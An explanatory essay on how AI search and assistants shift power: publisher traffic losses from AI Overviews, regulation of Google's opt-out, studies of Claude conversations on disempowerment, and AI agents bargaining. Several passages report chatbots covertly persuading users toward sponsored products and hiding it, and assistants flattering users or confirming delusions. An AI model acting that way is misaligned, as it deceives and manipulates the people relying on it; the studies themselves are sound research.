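Someone looking up the side effects of a medicine used to see about ten results from different organisations and had to decide which to open. Now they first see a short answer written by an AI model, which has already selected the sources to use and the disagreements to mention. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information and linked to fewer highly credible sources.

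The sources look better in a US study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Government websites made up 6 percent of the sources in AI summaries but only 2 percent of those in ordinary results, while news sites made up 5 percent of both. The two studies looked at different searches, so the quality of the sources may depend on what people ask. The loss of variety is easier to explain, because the typical summary in Pew's data was 67 words long, which leaves little room for differing views.

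Publishers earn money when people visit their sites, because visitors see advertisements and some subscribe. If a search engine's summary answers the reader's question, the reader has no need to visit, and the publisher earns nothing for supplying the answer.

### How many clicks an AI answer costs

Pew studied the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. The records contained 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18 percent produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of these visits. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. People stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

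Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The comparison does have a weakness, because longer searches were more likely to produce summaries. They appeared for 53 percent of searches with ten or more words, but only 8 percent of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

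Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided both problems in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by choosing at random who saw the AI answers. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a computer, and had them install an extension. For 374 people, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest got Google's fully conversational search. Over two weeks, the first two groups made 70,132 searches. About 42 percent of these triggered an AI answer, or would have without the extension, and the table covers only those.

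| | AI answer shown | AI answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The AI answers reduced clicks to other websites by 38 percent. The two groups behaved alike on searches where the extension had no AI answer to remove, which is good evidence that the answers caused the drop. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* reports that a revised version of the paper puts the drop at 39.8 percent. Only answers at the very top of the page had this effect.

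The total loss was smaller because most searches produced no AI answer, and people clicked about 0.63 times per search on those pages. Overall, 100 searches led to about 53 visits to other websites when Google showed AI answers for some of them, and 62 when it showed none. That drop of roughly 15 percent would grow if Google showed AI answers more often. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found a similar drop for one website in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. They compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages that AI Overviews presumably didn't affect, and estimated that the English ones lost about 15 percent of their traffic.

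Google also says the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this. Visitors stayed on the sites for about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not Google had shown them AI answers. People who lost the AI answers were just as satisfied with their searches, and over 95 percent either hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure. But the survey measured impressions, so it can't show whether AI answers left anyone better informed. The participants were also paid volunteers using desktop computers, and people on phones may behave differently.

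Publishers lost visitors, but Google's advertisers did not measurably lose clicks (last row of the table), so Google had no immediate financial reason to reverse the change. Ad clicks were too rare in the experiment to rule out a small effect.

Chatbots send even fewer people to other websites. Shi, Gu and Zhu report in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

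### Refusing the summary meant leaving search

Websites can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers, to ask AI companies not to collect their text for training. Since September 2023, they have been able to opt out of training Google's Gemini models without losing their place in Google Search. But opting out doesn't keep a site out of AI Overviews, because Google builds those from its search index.

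Until 2026, Liu explains, a publisher could stay out of Google's AI answers only by withdrawing its pages from Google Search or by forbidding Google to show any text from them, which also removed the description under each headline in the ordinary results. When Google tested a similar display in 2019, news publishers lost 45 percent of their traffic. The publisher of the Daily Mail told the UK competition authority that giving up Search was "not commercially viable".

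Economists call this a tie, because publishers had to accept a second deal to get something essential from Google. The invented figures below show how a tie affects bargaining.

| | One publisher's monthly income from Google |
|---|---|
| Google shows no AI answers | $10,000 |
| Google shows AI answers and the publisher takes part | $8,500 |
| The publisher leaves Google Search | $0 |
| The publisher leaves only the AI answers and a rival takes its place | $8,300 |
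| All publishers leave the AI answers and Google stops showing them | $10,000 |

If a publisher refuses, the tie raises its loss from $200 to $8,500 a month, so Google can use its articles without paying. Without the tie, the publisher could credibly threaten to leave, but Google would have a reason to pay only if rivals' articles wouldn't do just as well. If all the publishers left together, each would gain $1,500, but each is $200 better off staying while the others stay.

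On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features, and not to rank or display them differently in ordinary search results if they do. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) also requires Google to credit its sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers. Google has nine months to make all the changes, and the CMA expects the new controls to strengthen publishers in negotiations over payment.

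Google offered a setting of this kind to some UK site owners on 17 June and to all websites worldwide on 31 August. Google says using the setting does not affect a site's ranking.

### Why almost nobody used the way out

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their place in the ordinary results but disappeared from the AI answers. Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search, opted out for most of September, which provided a test case. Shortly before, Google had cited Zyppy in 6 of 10 AI answers on results pages where it ranked in the top ten. During the opt-out, Google cited it in none of 7 such answers.

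Almost no other site followed. Liu examined 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI companies, because these sites seemed most likely to want to opt out. A week after the setting opened to everyone, Google was still citing more than 99.5 percent of them. By mid-November, the share of sites that never appeared in AI answers had not risen among small or large sites. Even Chegg and Penske Media, which had sued Google over the tie, appeared as often as before. A US court dismissed both lawsuits in 2026, and the companies have appealed.

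So the search penalty wasn't what kept most of these sites in the AI answers. But staying doesn't show that publishers are happy with AI answers. In the table above, a publisher does better by staying whether or not the tie exists, even though AI answers have cost it $1,500 a month. Some publishers may have stayed for money, since the trade press reported in September that Google pays about a hundred of them for contributing to AI answers, but that can't explain why thousands of smaller sites stayed. Others may be waiting to see what happens, and eleven weeks is a short time. Liu's method could also miss a site that withdrew only one of its sections.

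Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out of AI answers would bring back publishers' readers. Opting out gives publishers control over their text, but the answer stays at the top of the page whether or not a particular publisher takes part. Links inside AI answers brought only about 8 percent of the clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

The CMA has not decided whether Google should have to pay publishers. In January 2026 it planned to wait 12 months to see what its first measures achieved before considering fair terms for publishers (*Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026). In June, after Google announced further AI changes to Search, the CMA said it could bring that work forward. Its separate fair ranking requirement of 17 June obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features.

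The European Commission is still investigating whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews without letting them refuse, in a case it opened in December 2025. It has since asked publishers whether they plan to use the new opt-out setting and which commercial factors influence their decision, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that answers were due on 28 August. The setting opened worldwide three days later, so most publishers had to judge it before they could try it.

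In October, five French publisher groups complained to the Commission about Google's AI Overviews and submitted evidence from the feature's launch in France on 22 July. The fine could reach 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission had already fined Google €460 million that summer for favouring its own services in search results, but that decision left out AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026).

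### Could fewer visits mean less to read?

A loss of visits could lead to further losses. A publisher with fewer visitors earns less and can pay for less reporting. Readers then find less independent material beyond the AI answer, which gives them another reason not to look further. Aral and colleagues warn that people could have much less incentive to create or report new information if AI search cuts traffic to the sources it depends on.

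The experiment measured only the first step, the loss of visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier. The survey doesn't establish how much of the fall was due to AI answers, or whether anyone published less as a result.

Some evidence for the later steps comes from other markets. Liu cites research on a stock photo marketplace that began admitting AI-generated images, after which sales of other images fell by 28 percent. In another case, photographers whose pictures were in an AI training set uploaded less and were more likely to leave the platform. But AI Overviews have increased activity in the Reddit communities they can cite. People post on Reddit for free, so a community may benefit from attention that would not pay for a newsroom.

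Google also has a reason to stop the process before it goes too far, since its answers would get worse without fresh sources. It could pay the publishers it can't replace, but small ones have little to bargain with. Google would also have to notice what was missing. If a local newspaper closes and nobody else investigates the council, people won't search for scandals they never heard about, and the AI answers will look as good as before.

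### When the assistant has something to sell

Advertising has also reached AI-generated answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that Google extended advertisements to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's test reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

Companies have so far mostly kept advertisements separate from what the AI writes. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews official policies as of May 2026. At that time, ChatGPT could show advertisements below its answers to users on its Free and Go plans. Meta said it might use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising. Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

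A company could earn more by having its chatbot recommend a sponsor's product in the chatbot's own words. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this would work in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people who often read e-books to choose one from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored, so without any influence, people would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

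| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

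A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that the chatbot was actually promoting. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, only 22 percent noticed any bias, though most of those who did could tell which books it was promoting.

Switching from search to a chatbot made little difference on its own, but telling the model to persuade had a large effect. Labels and a warning reduced that effect by less than 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to hide its intentions made it less persuasive, so a company that wanted to avoid detection would have to give up some sales. The model that hid its intentions still worked much better than a good position on a search page.

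The experiment doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. The sponsored titles were chosen at random, so they were probably as good as the others on average. People in the persuasion groups were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book rather than take a dollar. After they learned what had happened, the share who would keep it fell by about 5 percentage points. But real sponsors don't choose their products at random, and may pay most to promote the ones with the highest profit margins. Books are also a low-stakes purchase. An assistant's recommendations are worth more to a sponsor the more people rely on its judgement in general.

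*Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test in which a gentle instruction from the operator led most of 23 models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Users can make sponsored recommendations much rarer with a short request for a comparison table. The most effective request cut them by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people have to think of asking, and most participants in the book experiment didn't know they needed to.

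### Using an app you wish did not exist

People who keep using a product presumably benefit from it, or they would stop. Economists often use this reasoning to value free services. They ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service and treat that amount as its benefit.

The reasoning fails if the product also harms people who don't use it. Suppose a student would prefer that nobody used Instagram, but stays on it because all her friends arrange their evenings there. In their policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap, where many people feel pressured to use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it not to exist.

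Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth tested whether people stay on social media because others do, even when they would prefer that everyone left. The 2023 version of their paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, reports experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, with real money at stake. Users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, and $47 to do the same with Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

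Taken at face value, these answers mean that the average TikTok user is $28 worse off than if nobody used the app. A user who quit while others stayed would lose another $59 and be $87 worse off, so users stay. An economist who asked only the first question would have concluded that TikTok provides a benefit of $59. In the published version (2025), the standard measure also shows that students gain from the two platforms, but the result becomes negative when the effects on non-users are included.

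The $59 includes compensation for being left out, so it could rise without anyone becoming happier. If a university's clubs started announcing their meetings only on Instagram, students would want more money to leave, and the standard measure would show a larger benefit. For the same reason, growing use of a platform is poor evidence that its users have leverage over it.

The amounts may be unreliable for several reasons. Students know what it is like to go without an app, but few have lived on a campus where everyone does, so the second question is much harder to answer. Some may have offered money to express disapproval of social media, especially if they doubted that everyone would really leave. Their answers could suggest a trap where none exists. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. This could inflate the $59, but it would not explain why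 students would pay for everyone to leave.

Students may also be unusual. They live close together and share a social life, so being left out is very hard on them, and they could easily meet in person if the apps disappeared. A grandparent who uses Instagram to see photos from abroad might answer very differently. A four-week break also differs from a world without the platform, in which people might have built something better or moved to something worse. The Hamilton Project (2026), which published the policy brief, limits its summary of the finding to the students in the experiment.

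If the trap is real, it strengthens itself, because each person who joins makes it harder for others to stay away. Suppose 31 classmates use an app. Leaving would give each of them free time worth $20 but cost them $1 for every classmate who stayed. Anyone who left alone would lose $30 to gain $20, so nobody does. But if 11 left together, each of the remaining 20 would have only 19 classmates on the app and would gain $1 by leaving too. Each departure would increase the gain from leaving, so the rest would soon follow.

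Publishers can't count on a similar chain reaction. When one site leaves Google's AI answers, the remaining sites can take its place and receive its clicks, so the next site has no more reason to leave than before. The students need only enough people to start the chain reaction, but publishers would need an agreement that held until Google ran short of good sources.

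## What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show about handing over judgement

People who ask an AI assistant to recommend a book let it narrow their choices. Some also ask it whether their partner is lying, whether they are a good person, or what to write to an ex. If they accept the answers without thinking them over, they give up some of their judgement as well as their attention. People who no longer know what they want or what is going on get little from votes, boycotts or hard bargaining.

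*Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, carry this risk. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain wrote it as Anthropic employees. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the 2025 paper that named gradual disempowerment.

### Potential and actual harm

The study is about situational disempowerment, which people experience to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could tell them the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It could pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about the forest. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their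 view, which they submit because they are short of time.

Handing over judgement differs from losing leverage. Prisoners have very little power over anyone, but they can still understand their situation and act on their own values. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count as disempowerment either. Few people can navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, but Sharma and colleagues don't consider them disempowered.

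The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. They compared this to the position of doctors, who could disempower any patient because they control prescriptions and shape what patients believe about their own health, though a good doctor uses that position in the patient's interest. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user regretting having followed Claude's advice or acting on a false belief.

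### How the researchers counted

The sample consists of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. AI models did nearly all the reading:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as routine coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. If it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual harm.
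3. Opus 4.5 wrote a short description of what Claude and the user had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length.

The researchers worked from these group summaries, which protected users' privacy but kept them from checking most of the ratings against the conversations themselves.

A severe rating for beliefs meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion as fact. For values, it meant that the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and for actions, it meant that they handed over many decisions in different parts of their life. The table combines figures from the paper with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

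| | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.48% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 0.53% | about 0.05% | None found |
| Regretted or misaligned actions | 0.88% | about 0.02% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Roughly 720 conversations showed signs of actual harm involving beliefs, and 270 showed signs of actual harm involving actions. About one in ten conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs therefore showed signs that the user had adopted one, compared with one in fifty for actions.

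The risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, as did roughly 5 percent of those about health or society. In a chart in Anthropic's summary, the figure for relationships and lifestyle is closer to 9.5 percent. For software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of conversations, the rate was below 1 percent.

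### Letting Claude write the love letters

Personal relationships were also where users most often left their actions to Claude. In one group of conversations, people asked what to say before nearly every message to someone they were romantically interested in. Claude wrote each message in full, including emojis, and told them when to send it ("wait 3-4 hours"). They sent it with few or no changes and came back for the next one, often for 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

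The researchers' software grouped together about 50 cases in which users had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Some users regretted sending them, and many said the words didn't feel like their own, with typical comments such as "It wasn't me". Some of the messages led to rejection or worse arguments. People who had adopted false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were stalking them, mostly kept believing them.

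Uber's drivers have to accept a pay system they did not choose, but these users asked Claude for scripts and verdicts, and rarely objected to the ones it gave them. Asking for help with a message isn't harmful in itself, and a shy person may be glad to send better words than they could have written. It becomes harmful when the sender wouldn't stand by the message, which is hard for Claude or a researcher to know in advance.

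Signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority, had become attached to it, depended on it in daily life, or were in distress. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. People in that state may be less able than other users to judge the advice they get, even though they need it more.

### Could users' approval make it worse?

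Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a larger share of thumbs up than average. That share was well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

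Approval matters because AI companies train their models on human feedback. In a common method, people judge a model's answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict which answers they will like. The company then trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. If people like having their suspicions confirmed, this could teach the assistant to confirm more of them, and users who enjoyed the result would reward it again.

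Sharma and colleagues tested part of this loop with 360 invented conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the answer it scored highest from increasingly large sets of them. If the preference model had favoured disempowering answers, their share among its picks should have risen as the sets grew, but the share barely changed. On these prompts, training with this preference model would not have made the problem much worse or corrected it.

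There is also evidence that people's approval can favour better advice. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested how often AI models lose sight of what a person asking for advice is trying to achieve. Across 15 models, those rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, did so less often. This correlation weakens the argument that whatever users like must be bad for them. It doesn't show that optimising for votes would be safe, because more capable models may be better both at winning votes and at keeping track of a person's goal.

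Companies can also train against the behaviour directly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance and 25 percent of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. Anthropic built training scenarios around such pushback, and the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Other things changed between the two models, so the new scenarios may not account for the whole reduction.

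### Why the rate may have risen in 2025

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

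The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the rise continued for several months. People discussed risky topics more often as the year went on, but that explains only part of the rise because the rate also increased within those topics. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

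Better models could even have produced the trend by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 400 of them, users complain about faulty answers, and another 50, or 5 percent of the total, have moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If a better model reduces the complaints to 150, users rate only 750 conversations, and the same 50 make up 6.7 percent. Sharma and colleagues decline to name a cause for the trend. Anthropic says sycophancy has fallen from one generation of its models to the next, which is a reason to doubt that Claude simply became more flattering.

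### How much to trust the numbers

The researchers compared Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 conversations with one person's. Each conversation received seven ratings, one for each of the three kinds of potential and the four aggravating factors. Opus matched the person exactly in 74 percent of cases and was within one level in 96 percent.

Severe cases are so rare that misrating conversations by one level can greatly distort their count. Opus rated the potential for distorted beliefs as moderate in about 6,000 conversations and severe in about 1,140. If a person would have rated just 600 of those severe conversations as moderate, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong. The exact percentages are therefore much less reliable than the finding that severe cases are rare and cluster around personal topics. The checks on signs of actual harm were even weaker, because the researchers had only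 a few clear examples to test against.

Other errors would make the published rates too low. In a separate test, the screening model threw out about 12 percent of conversations with moderate or severe potential. The study also assessed each conversation on its own, so someone who sent a message that Claude had written, regretted it a week later and never mentioned it again would not appear among the cases of actual harm. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound.

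A Claude model judged other Claude models, and it may have shared some of their blind spots. Anthropic benefits if the problem looks rare, but two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, had already argued in print that AI could disempower people, which gave them an interest in finding the opposite. The researchers published their rating instructions, so others can apply the same test to another assistant, but outsiders can't rerun it on Anthropic's private conversations.

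Rates for other assistants could be higher or lower, since they behave differently and attract different users. Other chatbots also flatter users. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes research in the journal Science which found that chatbots tended to go along with users even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour.

The study also doesn't compare Claude with human advisers. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the research, thought a human adviser who talked fewer than ten people in 10,000 out of their own ability to reason would have a pretty good record. Friends also take sides in break-ups, but nobody has rated a similar number of their conversations.

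### What people do with the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 people, run for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had sought advice said they had followed it. So did 59.5 percent of the control group, which suggests that people take advice from a chatbot even in casual conversation.

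More than 60 percent of participants reported following advice even when an AI grader had rated it as high-stakes. But the advice did not make them happier in the long run than talking about hobbies would have. The advice was mostly sound, and the researchers filtered out the few messages that looked harmful, so the trial can't show how many people would have followed bad advice. It also relied on people's own reports of what they did.

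Repeated use may matter more than a single session. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Over the five days, participants felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it had personal information about them. In a separate task at the end, those with personalised chatbots accepted no more impossible suggestions than the others.

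Participants in two of the three groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice: those whose chatbot had no personal information and those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The drop did not occur in the third group, whose chatbot had information about them from a questionnaire. Friends and experts are the alternative to relying on a chatbot, so reluctance to ask them would make the chatbot harder to give up. Five days is too short to tell whether that reluctance lasts, and the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

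The Claude study found no actual value distortion, but this is weak reassurance because people seldom say that their values have changed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 people, measured their values before and after conversations with AI models and found that their priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns. A temporary shift could still affect decisions people make while it lasts.

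### When deferring helps

Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone need not be disempowering, but in practice it is hard to tell when it is. In one of their invented conversations, a three-year-old is having a tantrum because the television is off, and the parent asks whether to allow ten more minutes. Both of Claude's answers advise sticking to the limit and suggest what to say to the child. The grader counted one as disempowering because it gave direct instructions, but not the other, which added that the parent knew the child best. The preference model scored the direct answer higher. A parent dealing with a tantrum might prefer it too, and would lose very little by following it.

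Advice can also help people stand up to others. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, mostly through diaries, interviews and visits. One parent of an autistic son had not known what to ask his clinicians, but after using AI to learn about autism, felt able to judge their expertise. This increased the parent's leverage, because a parent who can recognise poor care has a reason to demand better or go elsewhere.

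The researchers, several of whom work at Google, warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting improvements in people's lives. The users with the least stable lives reported the largest gains and relied on chatbots for the most sensitive matters. Some of these users would probably have counted as vulnerable in the Claude study. Few of the 51 participants felt that AI had given them more say over society, and one described "a feeling of powerlessness" about where it was heading.

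Good advice is easier to define for money than for romance. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, following an AI model's advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what is optimal in standard economic models. Stanford GSB reports that in simulations, most people over 30 who followed the advice built up meaningful savings, while about 40 percent of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000. The advice handled sudden changes in income poorly, and real people may not stick to a plan for decades. But someone with savings can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one, so people could gain leverage by following advice they don't fully understand.

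Anthropic found users who said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't see or afford a professional. Telling them to rely on their own judgement would respect their autonomy, but it might leave them with an untreated illness or a debt they could have avoided.

The forum reader who asked about human advisers also suggested that good advice might slowly weaken people's habit of deciding for themselves, perhaps in far more conversations than the Claude study flagged. The study could not measure this. People might not miss the habit while the advice stayed good. But if a sponsor later paid to influence the assistant's answers, people who had stopped checking them would be slow to notice.

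## AI agents that bargain for people

An AI agent can act for its user as well as advise them, for example by agreeing to a price or accepting a contract in their name. This could give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly firms and the rich can afford today. It would also make people's leverage depend on how good their agent is and whose interests it serves.

### A market where only the agents haggled

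Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Each employee then got an agent and a $100 budget. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with the employees first.

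The agents traded in four separate markets at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

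The stronger agents got better prices. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each figure is about a fifth of the $12 median price. These estimates may be somewhat too high because, although people were assigned models at random, the trades themselves were not random, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

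The table applies these differences to an item that would sell for $20 if both sides had Haiku.

| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has Haiku | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Seller has Opus | $22.68 | $20.23 |

Each side gains by upgrading from Haiku to Opus, whichever model the other uses, but if both upgrade, the price barely moves. Suppose Opus costs each side an extra $1 per deal. If both upgrade, the seller ends up 77 cents worse off than when both had Haiku, the buyer is $1.23 worse off, and the company that supplies the agents collects an extra $2. The two lamp sellers who bought advertising from Amazon had the same problem.

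Opus may mostly have won deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Upgrading could still benefit everyone if stronger agents also found trades that weaker ones missed, but the deal counts show no sign of this. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, yet the real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of about 196 across the four markets (782 in all).

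### Losses that people don't see

Participants rated how fair each deal was, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those they got with Haiku.

A split of 17 to 11 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that people couldn't tell the difference. Some may have had good reasons to prefer Haiku's results, such as getting something they liked more at a slightly worse price. On the other hand, participants could compare the results of all four markets, which customers of a real service could not.

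Companies usually have to improve a bad service because customers complain or leave. Someone who overpays by $2.45 on each of 20 purchases a year loses $49, so it would be worth paying $30 a year for a better agent, but they won't look for one if their deals seem fair. Uber's drivers at least knew what they had earned the year before and could pool their records. When Anthropic's Haiku model sold a lab-grown ruby for $35, the owner could find out that its Opus model would have got $65, but only because Anthropic had tried both.

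Tougher instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the effect was not statistically significant after Anthropic adjusted for this. Buyers who gave their agents the same instruction didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that these results conflict somewhat with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions affected how well their agents performed.

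The participants were volunteers who worked together at the company that made the agents, which may be one reason why 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. They traded cheap goods and had no strong reason to exploit one another. The interviews gave the agents little information, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. In a market with large sums and hostile sellers, the gap between agents could be bigger and people might watch their deals more closely.

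### Simulated haggling over cars and houses

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine AI models negotiate with one another over real cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget that it was supposed to stay within and avoid revealing.

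The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared its negotiations against itself with its negotiations against three weaker models. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 percent less. These averages come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates the results.

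In Project Deal, by contrast, a weak agent cost buyers and sellers about the same. Buyers in the simulation may have had less to lose than sellers, because even the strong buyer agent got only 6 percent off the retail price. A weak buyer agent that got no discount would have paid only about 6.5 percent more. A strong buyer agent could talk a weak seller agent down much further.

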